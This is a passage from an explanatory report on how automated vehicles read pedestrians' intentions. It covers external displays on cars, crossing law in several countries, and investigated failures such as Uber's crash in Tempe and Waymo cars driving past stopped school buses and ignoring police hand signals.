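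Whether a pedestrian is exploiting the car also depends on who has priority. A pedestrian who goes first at a zebra crossing is using a legal right. Exploitation is a problem where the car has priority, or where so many people cross that the traffic never gets a turn. It is uncertain how often people would exploit cars. Ricci and colleagues, who held focus groups and online discussions around Bristol, treated it as an open question whether pedestrians would take advantage of more deferential cars.

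Edging forward also requires a better reading of people than stopping does. The commissions gave the example of pedestrians surrounding a casualty in the road. A human driver would see that they are not going to move and should not have to, but a machine might detect only a crowd blocking its way. The charity DeafblindUK pointed to people who are deaf or blind, or who cannot easily get out of the way, and would accept edging only if the sensors stopped the vehicle before any contact. The Freight Transport Association would have allowed edging among people who were moving, but not towards people standing still. Many respondents wanted the vehicle to hand control back to a person in such cases, which would not work if the vehicle had no driver.

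### Slowing down to find out

A car that is still 40 metres from a pedestrian can slow down before deciding whether to stop or drive on. The Upper Austrian tribunal required the driver who approached two schoolchildren to slow down. Covering 40 metres at 20 kilometres an hour instead of 50 takes about four seconds longer. That gives the car more time to observe, and the drop in speed gives the pedestrian something to react to.

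A pedestrian's behaviour depends on the car's. *Behavior and intent estimations of road users for autonomous vehicles*, a patent document, gives the example of a pedestrian at the roadside who wants to cross but won't step out unless the vehicle slows down. While the car keeps its speed, this person looks much like someone who doesn't want to cross, but the two are likely to behave differently once the car slows. Another patent document, *Predicting Behaviors of Road Agents Using Intermediate Intention Signals*, similarly separates intention from behaviour. It estimates an intention that is largely independent of what the automated vehicle does, and a behaviour that may depend on it.

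Some invented figures show how much a car can learn by slowing down. Suppose again that 30 per cent of the people standing at a crossing want to cross. When a car slows down, 80 per cent of those who want to cross respond within two seconds, for example by stepping forward. Five per cent of the others make a similar movement by chance.

If the person responds, the probability that they want to cross rises from 30 to 87 per cent (0.24 ÷ 0.275), and the car should stop. If the person does not respond, the probability falls to about 8 per cent (0.06 ÷ 0.725), which is still above the 2 per cent threshold, so the car should keep yielding. If another two seconds pass without a response, the probability falls to about 1.9 per cent, and the car may go, ready to stop again if the person moves. This resembles the Austrian rule that a short hesitation does not count against a pedestrian but lingering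 eventually does.

The calculation treats each two seconds without a response as fresh evidence, which is wrong for somebody looking at a phone, because a person who has not noticed the car slowing down is unlikely to notice it two seconds later. A car that followed these figures would have set off at about the same moment as the man in the Vienna case, just as the lorry driver did. The car should therefore wait longer for people who have not looked up, or use a model that accounts for where people are looking.

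A car also has to slow down early enough for the pedestrian to see it slowing. In August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell while crossing a San Francisco street with her father, who said a Waymo stopped within 13 feet (about four metres) of her. Maxwell (2026), in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*, reports that the father thought the car had nearly run her over, while Waymo maintained that it would not have hit her. Both could be right, since people in front of a car may have no way to know that it will stop in time.

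## Can a vehicle make its own intentions clear?

The father in San Francisco had no way of knowing that the Waymo would stop. With a human driver, he might have looked for a face or a raised hand. Researchers and manufacturers have proposed replacing these cues with lights, text or symbols on the outside of a vehicle that show other road users what it is doing. Researchers call these displays external human-machine interfaces, or eHMIs.

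A car's intentions matter because pedestrians act on what they expect it to do. Someone who can see that a car is going to wait is more likely to step forward, which makes their intention to cross easy to recognize. But a display of the car's intentions can also persuade someone to step out when they shouldn't.

### Replacing the driver

Interviewers for the European project CityMobil2 asked 664 people in Greece, France and Switzerland about slow automated shuttles they had just encountered. *How do we study pedestrian interaction with Automated Vehicles?* (Merat, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports that respondents wanted some message from the vehicle and gave the highest rating to one showing that the vehicle had detected them.

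It is less clear that a missing driver changes what pedestrians do. Merat and colleagues also describe a virtual-reality experiment in which the approaching car had an attentive driver, a driver looking down or no driver. Participants' crossing behaviour was the same in all three cases, although their questionnaire answers differed. This fits the photograph study by AlAdawy and colleagues, in which most people could not see where a driver 15 metres away was looking.

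Designers have tried many replacements for a driver's signals. The simplest is a band of light, often cyan, that pulses slowly when the car is giving way. Amber and red would be easier to notice, but they already have meanings in traffic. Other displays use text, symbols borrowed from traffic lights, or images projected onto the road. *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, a study of benefits for elderly people, combined several of these. The car showed a red pedestrian while driving and a black hand on amber while slowing down. Once it had stopped, it showed a green pedestrian with the words "Veuillez Traverser" (please cross), and its lights projected a crosswalk onto the road.

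Some designs add sound, the only one of these signals that a blind pedestrian can use. The people interviewed for CityMobil2 preferred ordinary lights and beeps to text and spoken words.

Some displays describe the car, with words such as "Braking", while others instruct the pedestrian, with words such as "Walk". This difference matters for both safety and the law.

### What people say and what they do

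People generally like displays on automated cars. In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems*, Marcus, Pitts and Motamedi (2025) asked 153 people online how they would cross in front of a fully automated car at a zebra crossing without traffic lights. They then asked about the same car with a text display, a speedometer, a pedestrian silhouette, a label marking it as automated, and a loudspeaker. With these features, 80 per cent said they would feel safer and 15 per cent less safe. The share who would wait for the car to stop and then cross in front of it fell from 41 to 30 per cent.

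With the display, the share of respondents who said they would cross immediately rose from 0.65 to 8.5 per cent, or from one person to 13. Crossing immediately was the riskiest answer on offer, so the increase is a warning sign as well as a sign of confidence. The survey is weak evidence of behaviour because nobody crossed a road, and because everyone answered without the display before answering with it, which may have hinted at the result the researchers expected.

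Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026), in *eHMI for All*, put 40 people aged 21 to 30 into virtual reality as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. In every scene an automated car gave way to them, with or without a cyan light band. The band raised their average feeling of safety from 0.64 to 1.62 on a scale from −3 to +3, and their trust from 2.97 to 3.72 out of 5. The band accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in safety ratings that other factors did not explain (partial eta squared of 0.55), a large effect.

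Behaviour changed much less. Pedestrians took about as long to step into the road with the band as without it. With the band, drivers entered the junction 1.3 seconds sooner and cyclists 1.4 seconds later. In the drivers' scene, German priority rules required each of three cars to wait for another. A signal is especially useful in such a deadlock.

The experiment tested the band under favourable conditions. The car always gave way, and the written instructions said the band would blink as soon as the car intended to let the participant cross. Even so, some participants complained that the signal came at the last second. Colley and colleagues recommend a signal that starts when the car is still three to five seconds away.

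### Two lanes

A display on one car can mislead a pedestrian about another. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had 45 people aged 20 to 28 each cross a virtual street 18 times while a headset tracked where they looked. The street had two lanes of automated cars, and the cars in each lane had no display, a description such as "Braking", or an instruction such as "Walk".

The table gives the average wait before crossing and the average margin in the near lane, which is the time between the pedestrian leaving the car's path and the car arriving there. A range means the average varied with the type of display.

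| Cars with displays | Wait before crossing | Margin in the near lane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 s | 2.6 s |
| Near lane only | 7.6–8.9 s | 1.7–1.8 s |
| Far lane only | 9.1–9.5 s | 2.0 s |
| Both lanes | 13.4–15.0 s | 1.2–1.9 s |

Displays in a single lane shortened people's wait, as intended, but also reduced the safety margin. With displays in both lanes, people waited longer than with no displays, and the margin was still smaller. Ye and colleagues class a margin below 1.5 seconds as a serious conflict.

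The worst results came when a car stopping in the far lane showed "Walk" while the cars in the near lane kept going. If the near cars had no display, this misled 24 of the 45 participants, whereas "Braking" in the same position misled five. The researchers inferred this from behaviour, counting people as misled if they looked at the near cars and waited for less time than was normal in comparable trials. Participants still rated instructions like "Walk" as more useful and satisfying than descriptions like "Braking", so designers who follow pedestrians' preferences would choose the more misleading kind.

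One possible remedy is to link the displays of neighbouring cars. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) tested this idea. One participant trusted the display more because it changed when the car detected other vehicles. Another took a Wi-Fi symbol to mean that the cars were communicating, then saw a car drive on without yielding and began to doubt it. Linking doesn't help with human drivers in the next lane, whose cars have no such display.

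### Is the car stopping for me?

Cars slow down for many reasons besides letting a pedestrian cross. In *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024) tested whether pedestrians can tell when a car is stopping for them. Thirty people with an average age of 25 stood beside a virtual single-lane road, with a queue of traffic at a red light 34 metres further on. A car approached at 30 miles per hour and braked. It stopped for the participant in 24 of every 30 trials, and in the other six it braked more gently and drove past to join the queue.

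The car either had no display, showed a pulsing cyan band, or flashed its headlights three times, which most British drivers understand as giving way. The signals came on in both situations. The table shows how often people crossed while the car was between 6 and 39 metres away, when its intention was hardest to judge.

| Signal | Car stopping for the pedestrian | Car slowing for the queue |
|---|---|---|
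| None | 21% | 11% |
| Cyan band | 21% | 7% |
| Flashing headlights | 34% | 17% |

Even without a signal, people crossed about twice as often when the car was stopping for them as when it wasn't, so they were learning something from its braking. Flashing headlights made them more willing to cross in both situations, but not clearly better at telling the two apart.

Cars hit participants 14 times, and 11 of these collisions followed flashing headlights. Those 11 made up about 6 per cent of the trials in which the headlights flashed and the car was only joining the queue, compared with a collision rate of less than 1 per cent in the other two conditions. The cyan band caused fewer accidents, probably because it was unfamiliar and people largely ignored it. A signal has to be familiar to be useful, but this also makes it more dangerous when it is misdirected.

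A well-programmed car would not signal that it was giving way when it was only joining a queue. But a pedestrian further along the road might mistake a signal to someone else as meant for them, because a band of light visible from every side cannot show whom the car is giving way to. The interACT project also tested directional signal lamps, which might reduce the problem.

### Trusting a display that is wrong

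Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues studied what happens when a reliable display fails in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2020). Researchers explained to sixty people what a car's light meant, then had each of them make 50 crossings in a room-sized simulator in Leeds. The light came on in 18 of the first 36 crossings, and the car gave way each time. On the 37th, the light came on but the car kept going at 48 kilometres an hour.

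Thirty-five per cent of the participants walked onto the road. The light came on when the car was 38 metres away, a distance it covered in under three seconds, about as long as people need to walk across a single lane. In normal trials, some participants had seen the light one second before the car began to brake and others one second after. The researchers expected the first group to make the mistake more often, but found no significant difference.

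Trust fell after the failure, but how long such doubt lasts is less certain. In *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019), wrong messages sharply reduced trust and perceived safety, but both recovered very quickly. In the headlight experiment, by contrast, participants became more cautious as the trials went on, and 13 of the 14 collisions happened in the first two of three blocks.

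The frequency of errors may explain the difference. The headlights misled people in one trial out of five, often enough for them to learn to watch the car instead. Displays on real vehicles would have to be right far more often, so pedestrians would get little practice in doubting them. In an 18-person virtual-reality study by Colley, Bajrovic and Rukzio (2022), *Effects of Pedestrian Behavior, Time Pressure, and Repeated Exposure on Crossing Decisions*, repeated exposure to displays increased trust and shortened crossing times. Better displays would cause fewer accidents overall, but each failure would probably catch more people off guard.

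### A display that reads the pedestrian

If too many messages distract people, a car could show a message only when one is needed. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, built a display that turns on only when the pedestrian's and the car's plans seem to conflict.

The method starts with the point where their paths cross. If the car will reach that point in *T* seconds, and the pedestrian is *d* metres away from it and walking at speed *v*, the pedestrian would need an acceleration of

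*a* = 2(*d* − *vT*) / *T*²

to arrive at the same moment. Suppose the pedestrian is 4 metres away, walking at 1 metre per second. If the car arrives in 2 seconds, *a* is +1, so the pedestrian would have to speed up to meet it and will probably let it go first. If the car arrives in 8 seconds, *a* is slightly negative, and the pedestrian will probably cross first. The same calculation works with the roles reversed. The researchers used 275 encounters filmed by drones to learn where the boundary between going first and giving way lies.

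The system then gives the car and the pedestrian each a number between 0 and 1, which is high if the movements point towards going first. Calling these *s*<sub>c</sub> and *s*<sub>p</sub>, it calculates a cooperation score:

score = *s*<sub>c</sub>(1 − *s*<sub>p</sub>) + *s*<sub>p</sub>(1 − *s*<sub>c</sub>)

The display comes on when the score is below 0.9 and both parties are about to go or both are hanging back. If one party's value is 0.95 and the other's is 0.05, the score is about 0.91 and the display stays off. If both values are 0.95, because both parties are about to go, the score is about 0.10 and the display comes on.

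In a virtual reality study, 32 people crossed in front of a car that gave way. The encounter took 10.1 seconds on average with no display, 8.8 seconds with a display that came on at 25 metres, and 7.6 seconds with a new display. People also rated how much attention they paid to the rest of the traffic. The average rating was 7.3 out of 10 with no display, 6.3 with the fixed-distance display, and 7.0 with the new one. When the car did not give way, the new display came on in only 17 of 32 trials.

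These are good results, although the researchers asked participants to cross as quickly as possible, which favours anything that speeds up decisions. The system reads intentions only in the narrow sense of forecasting from speeds and distances who will go first. If someone standing still at a zebra crossing wants to cross but expects the car to drive on, the system would treat them as having agreed to wait. The car would drive past without showing any message, although German or Austrian law would require it to stop.

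### Braking as a message

Braking makes a car safer however the pedestrian interprets it, because a car travelling at 20 kilometres an hour can stop within a few metres. A light band doesn't slow the car, and it can come on while the car is still travelling at 50.

A vehicle can't easily make its intentions clear by braking, because people notice braking late. Merat and colleagues report an experiment in which people could cross between two cars, the second of which was slowing down. Of the crossings, 51 per cent happened before the second car began to brake, only 18 per cent while it was slowing, and 31 per cent after it had stopped.

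The headlight experiment helps explain this. The two cars began braking at the same distance, one to stop for the pedestrian and the other for the queue. After a second and a half, one was travelling at about 35 kilometres an hour and the other at about 40, and both were still more than 20 metres away. That is a small difference to judge from the kerb. A car that braked more firmly at the start and stopped well short of the crossing would make its intention obvious sooner. But firm braking increases the risk of a rear-end collision, so it is better for the car to brake early than to brake hard.

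Experiments with hidden drivers also suggest that pedestrians judge a car's intentions by its movement. In these "Wizard of Oz" experiments, a person secretly drives a car that looks automated. *Pedestrians' Understanding of a Fully Autonomous Vehicle's Intent to Stop* describes one that suggested people prefer to decide for themselves when to cross, based on the car's speed and distance, as they do today. Merat and colleagues describe others in which the person in the apparent driver's seat seemed to be asleep or absorbed in a newspaper, and pedestrians did not feel safe crossing in front of the car. A sleeping driver is probably more alarming than an empty seat, so those reactions are weak evidence of how people react to driverless taxis.

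Respondents to the online survey by Marcus and colleagues gave a similar answer. Asked which features were most necessary, they put the car's movement second, behind the text display and ahead of the speedometer, the silhouette and the loudspeaker.

### From the simulator to the street

Most of the evidence on displays comes from simulators. Of eleven recent studies that Sun and colleagues list, three were field experiments, and the others used virtual reality, videos or pictures. One reason is that it would be unethical to show a "Walk" sign on a real car that isn't going to stop.

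Some participants take more risks with simulated cars because the cars can't hurt them. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues excluded one person whom the car had hit in 17 of the 18 trials in which it was slowing for the queue. Kaleefathullah and colleagues excluded seven people who had repeatedly walked out in front of cars that were not giving way. The 35 per cent figure therefore probably overstates how many people would step out in front of a real car. Comparisons between displays are more reliable, because the lack of danger affects every condition.

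Simulators may also exaggerate the benefits. Participants who know the experiment is about displays will probably notice a cyan band on a virtual road with little else to look at. On a real street, shop windows, sunlight and other cars make it harder to notice. This may be why people in simulators react to displays, while people in the hidden-driver experiment preferred to judge by the car's movement. The participants were also mostly students or others in their twenties, whereas the law gives particular protection to children and to people who cannot see or move easily.

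Manufacturers presented displays on concept cars in the 2010s, and Jaguar Land Rover tried virtual eyes. In 2018 Drive.ai launched self-driving cars in Texas with screens to warn pedestrians. None of the experiments described here tested a display from a driverless taxi fleet in service, so they don't show how well such a fleet's signals work.

Standards are at an early stage. In 2018 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/TR 23049, a technical report on external visual communication from automated vehicles, but its technical reports only give information and do not set requirements. Colley and colleagues describe the report as a first effort and argue that their results strengthen the case for a universal standard. One of their participants wanted the same signals on every automated vehicle because otherwise "it's too confusing and too hard to learn". Existing traffic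 rules already limit some designs, since under the Highway Code, drivers should not flash their headlights to give way.

### Whether a display helps to meet the legal duty

The German, Austrian and French duties depend on what the pedestrian recognisably wants, and a light band gives no information about that. A car that stops meets the duty whether or not it lights its band. If it shows "Don't walk" and drives past someone who recognisably wants to cross, it has broken the law, and the message is evidence that the car had detected them.

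If a car displayed "Don't walk" at a zebra crossing, the company could not defend itself by pointing out that the pedestrian obeyed. Austria's highest administrative court does not consider that pedestrians have waived priority when they stop because a car keeps coming, and stopping because of the car's display is no more voluntary. The message is therefore wrong at a zebra crossing, though it could be useful where the car has priority.

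"Walk" has a different problem, because it is an electronic version of the wave that the Highway Code discourages. The two-lane experiment measured the danger behind that advice. Marcus and colleagues criticise their own design on similar grounds, since a car may signal that it is yielding without having detected some other danger. A description such as "Giving way" avoids both problems, because it leaves the decision to the pedestrian and covers only what the car itself will do.

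A display might still help the car to work out what a pedestrian intends. In the earlier example of a car that slows down to find out, 80 per cent of the people who wanted to cross responded within two seconds, and someone who did not respond still had about an 8 per cent chance of wanting to cross. If a display raised the response rate to 95 per cent and nothing else changed, that chance would fall to about 2.2 per cent (0.015 ÷ 0.68), and the car would learn nearly as much in two seconds as it would in four without the display. The 95 per cent is invented, but the shorter hesitation that Sun and colleagues measured, 3.5 seconds instead of 5.6, suggests that a display does lead people to respond sooner.

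A visual signal works only for people who are looking. The man with the phone in Vienna would have missed a light band, and so would a blind pedestrian. If a car treated their lack of response as evidence that they did not want to cross, the display would make the car's judgment of their intentions less accurate. A sound would at least give them something to respond to.

Displays could also shift risk onto pedestrians. If people became used to waiting for a light, companies might argue that someone who stepped out before seeing one was careless. The Vienna judgment gives this argument little support, because if pedestrians need not look at the driver, they should not have to look for a light either.

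A pedestrian who trusts a faulty display is in a weaker legal position. Germany's Federal Court of Justice expects pedestrians to glance to the sides before crossing, so a court could find someone partly to blame for walking out in front of a car that plainly wasn't slowing down, even though the car's light had invited them to cross. Designers can reduce this risk by making the light come on only after the brakes have started to slow the car, but people would then get the message later, which is what participants in the cyan band experiment complained about.

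## What have driverless vehicles got wrong with pedestrians, school buses and police officers?

A driverless car's external lights can only show what its software has decided, and the software has made some bad decisions. In several cases, a regulator, an accident investigator or the company itself has described the fault in enough detail to show where it began.

A driverless car's software must perceive what is on the road, infer what people mean to do, and decide which of its goals or rules comes first. A fault at any step can send the car past someone it should have stopped for, but each step needs a different repair. If a car detects a stop sign but drives on because its software gave another goal priority, better cameras won't fix the problem.

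### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

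The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at 44 miles per hour and was about 110 metres away, far more than it needed to stop. But the software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to unknown object and back, and later to bicycle. With each change it discarded the record of where she had been, so it treated her as either stationary or travelling along a lane in the same direction as the car. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

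The car therefore detected Herzberg but failed to identify her, so it wrongly predicted where she was going. A person who had watched her for two seconds would have known she was crossing, because she was walking steadily across the lanes.

Uber's effort to prevent needless hard braking made matters worse. By 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software had calculated that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second while it checked whether the danger was real. The car began to slow 0.2 seconds before the impact and hit Herzberg at about 39 miles per hour. The operator had been looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety management as a contributing factor.

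Herzberg did not have the right of way where she crossed, because Arizona requires pedestrians outside a crosswalk to yield to vehicles. Drivers must still take care not to hit pedestrians, whatever those pedestrians intend. To meet that duty, the car needed to predict only her path, as most published prediction models are designed to do.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and removed the one-second delay. When the company ran the recorded sensor data through the revised software, the simulated car began braking more than four seconds before impact. Test cars no longer work like the one in Tempe, but in the later failures the software also detected the right object and then responded wrongly.

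### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation five days later. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), it was drop-off time, and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The child ran from behind a double-parked SUV across the street towards the school. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries.

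The established facts don't suggest that the car misread the child's intention. The child evidently meant to cross, but no driver in the car's position could have recognised this before the child came out from behind the SUV. A prediction model can't use the posture or walking direction of someone the car's sensors haven't detected.

A careful driver could, however, have known that children were nearby. Under the German principle of trust, a row of double-parked cars near a school at drop-off time would be a reason not to count on others to stay off the road. NHTSA is similarly asking whether the car was cautious enough for that place and time of day. Its investigation also covers speed limits and what the car did after the impact. The NTSB has opened its own investigation.

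Waymo said in January that its car had detected the child as soon as they began to emerge, and had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting them. According to the company's model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. The comparison assumes a starting speed of 17 miles per hour, but the regulator wants to know whether the car should have been going that fast.

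Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so on Waymo's figures a slightly slower car, travelling at just under 16 miles per hour, would have stopped before reaching the child if it had braked equally hard from the same point (the square root of 17² − 6² is about 15.9). This result is rough because the figures are rounded. But if the investigators find a fault, it is more likely to be in the choice of speed than in how the car read the child.

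### Cars that waited for a school bus and then drove on

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, its red lights flash and a stop sign swings out from its left side. Other drivers must stop until the lights go off and the sign folds back in.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a Waymo in Atlanta that came out of a side street on the right of a school bus and stopped at first. It then steered round the front of the bus and drove away along the left side, passing close to children who were getting off and then passing the extended stop arm. A local television station broadcast a video of this (Michigan Public, 2025), and NHTSA opened an investigation.

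In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall, a manufacturer's formal notice to the regulator of a defect and its remedy. For a driverless fleet, the remedy is usually a software update rather than a workshop repair. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 driving systems, all of which the company believed had the defect.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues a software release that changes how its cars predict other road users' intended behaviour; most cars receive it in mid-September |
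| 22 September | The Atlanta incident; Waymo dates the first known case of the defect to the same day |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a correction ahead of its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | All affected cars receive the correction |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the correction was adequate |

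According to Waymo, its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. After the August release, the software sometimes estimated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then prioritized clearing the path, and the car drove past the flashing lights.

These cars had detected the bus, since they had stopped or were stopping for it. Their inference that a vehicle needed them to clear its path was wrong, at least when that vehicle was the school bus, because a bus with its stop arm out isn't waiting for anyone to move. But this error led to an offence only because the software ranked getting out of the way above waiting for the children. The stop signal would still have applied even if a car had correctly inferred that, for example, an ambulance behind it needed to pass.

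That ranking may have been wrong for a long time. Waymo says the feature existed before August and caused this behaviour only after the company changed the prediction method. Testing how often a new prediction method's forecasts come true would not necessarily reveal such a problem, because it appears only when another part of the software uses the forecast.

After the correction, cars no longer rank clearing the path above staying still for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. This is better than only improving the prediction, which would have made the offence rarer without removing its cause.

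Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and of no collisions. NHTSA estimated that the fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, which works out to roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles. But the relevant figure for a driver's duty towards school buses is how often a car drove past a stopped bus when it met one. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had met a stopped bus. It also asked for video showing each car's planned path beside the paths its software had predicted for other road users. Investigators could use this video to see whether a car had misjudged somebody or had judged correctly and driven on anyway.

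By 24 November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its stopped buses and had asked the company to stop driving at the times when pupils get on and off. In an email sent that day, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the head of the defects office at NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, asked Waymo whether it would file a recall. Waymo later did so voluntarily. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, told The Robot Report that the company's record on injuries to pedestrians was strong, but that high standards meant recognising when its cars' behaviour should be better.

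### After the correction

Five more incidents occurred in Austin in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of the cars involved may not yet have had the update, since it did not reach the whole fleet until 17 November.

That explanation does not account for the incidents behind the November 2026 query, which covers 2,895 cars. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), quoting the regulator's filing, reports that a majority of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The total is confidential, so "a majority" could mean a handful of cases or several dozen. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will assess whether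 the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has not found that the remedy failed.

According to Waymo's recall report, its engineers found the defect while analysing an increase in the rate at which cars passed buses with the arm extended. An increase suggests that some cars were already doing so before the August release, presumably for other reasons. The correction stops a car from moving off to clear the path for somebody. It would not help a car that fails to detect the arm, for instance because it approaches from the other side of the bus, as the car in Atlanta did. The later incidents could therefore have been caused by perception, inference or some other priority.

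Waymo replied to the query that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that this refers to school bus citations. If so, the cars have improved, or at least the authorities have caught fewer of them. The claim is compatible with NHTSA's count, because the later incidents may have happened mainly between November and March. A citation also depends on somebody recording the car and reporting it. The first known case of the defect, in September 2025, did not lead to a citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring.

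The incidents matter even though Waymo reported no collisions, because the law requires traffic to stop so that children don't have to judge whether a car will wait. In one Austin case, a driverless car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing the street.

### An officer who disappears from view

In July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless systems about what it called a clear pattern of their vehicles interfering with police officers and other emergency workers. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. The regulator said that such scenes are not rare "edge cases" and told the companies to make handling them a priority.

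On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall over how its cars responded to people directing traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a Waymo followed an officer's directions, its view of the officer was then temporarily blocked, and a collision followed. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. By that account, the car stopped as ordered, then set off again once it could no longer detect the officer.

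If so, the car read the gesture correctly, which engineers might have expected to be the hard part. At a busy junction, any passing lorry can hide an officer for a few seconds. The car's mistake was to treat the order as over when the officer disappeared, whereas a driver who loses sight of a red light behind a lorry doesn't assume it has turned green.

In the Vorarlberg case, doubt about what happened behind a passing lorry helped the driver because he was the accused. But a driver who isn't sure whether an officer has let traffic go has to keep waiting.

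Waymo completed a software update on 6 November, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall. It filed a second recall, over closed freeway lanes, on the same day as the first, and said the two would strengthen how its cars handle such situations. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the company described them as standard steps in its approach to safety. Rivers puts the number of cars at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet, while The Machine Record mentions a report of 3,871.

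### A patrol car that zigzags

California's highway patrol sometimes slows a whole freeway with a traffic break, in which a patrol car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can overtake it. This gives workers ahead time to remove debris or clear an accident. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan describes meeting one soon after he moved to the state. He was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind, reasoning that an officer weaving with the lights on didn't want drivers to race past.

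In November 2026, a Waymo tried to overtake a patrol car during a traffic break, driving briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. The software may have missed the flashing lights, or it may have registered them and still treated the patrol car as a slow vehicle to pass. Either way, the car did not do what the officer evidently wanted. Hogan thought a collision was unlikely because Waymo's cars are good at not hitting things, but he worried that a car could enter a stretch of road that workers or police officers believed to be closed.

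The incident contributed to California's decision to bar Waymo from the state's freeways that month, but the main reason was that its cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Waymo then suspended freeway trips across the country. It said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries and that it was still working on a remedy.

In an earlier recall over construction zones, Waymo wrote that its cars could enter the zones because they wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). In the first case, the car had detected the zone and driven in anyway, much as other cars had driven past school buses they had already stopped for.

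### Fixed commands and duties that need inference

A stop arm and a traffic break both hold up traffic, but they require quite different things of a driver. The law fixed the arm's single meaning in advance, so a driver doesn't need to work out whether the children want to cross or whether the bus is about to leave. NHTSA classes a school bus's signs and signals as traffic control devices, along with ordinary road signs and markings. As with Oregon's school patrols, someone else has already dealt with the question of what the children will do.

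Developers can therefore program a fixed command as a constraint. While a school bus's stop arm is out, no estimate of anyone's intentions, however confident, should be able to move the car. Section 545.066 of the Texas Transportation Code allows a driver to proceed when the bus moves off, when its signal stops, or when the bus driver signals the other driver to proceed. That last condition requires an explicit signal from the bus driver, so the software's guess that the bus driver wants the car out of the way does not meet it.

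In a traffic break, by contrast, there is no command to obey until the driver has understood what the patrol car is doing. The driver has only the car's lights and its odd path across the lanes to go on, and no list of signs would cover every way in which an officer might improvise. A pedestrian who recognisably wants to cross at a zebra crossing creates the same kind of duty. In both cases, a car that doesn't infer intentions will break the rule or have to stop for almost anything.

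The feature that moved Waymo's cars past school buses was meant to keep them out of the way of priority vehicles. Waymo could not have solved the problem by switching off the inference altogether, because NHTSA's July letter demanded that driverless cars get out of the way of emergency workers, and to do that a car has to infer where an ambulance is trying to go. The car has to ignore that inference in front of a school bus's stop arm, so the developer has to rank the stop-arm rule above the rule about making way.

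When a car sees a hand signal, it has to infer whether the gesture is an order, whom it addresses, and whether the person has the authority to give it. Hogan lists awkward cases, such as somebody who isn't a police officer waving the car through a red light, or a detour that leads onto a freeway where the car isn't allowed to drive. Once the car has correctly understood an order to stop, it has nothing more to infer, because the order is as fixed as a red light and lasts until somebody with authority lifts it. The November recall concerned the period after a car has understood the order.

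Even the school-bus rule requires some inference in borderline cases. NHTSA is investigating, among other behaviours, driverless vehicles passing a bus that is only preparing to let children on or off, for example when its arm has begun to extend. A car that waited for the arm to extend fully before braking could already be beside the bus. The car therefore has to infer what the bus driver is about to do, and that inference should only make it stop sooner. If the software mistakes a brief pause for a stop to let children on or off, the car waits a few seconds unnecessarily.

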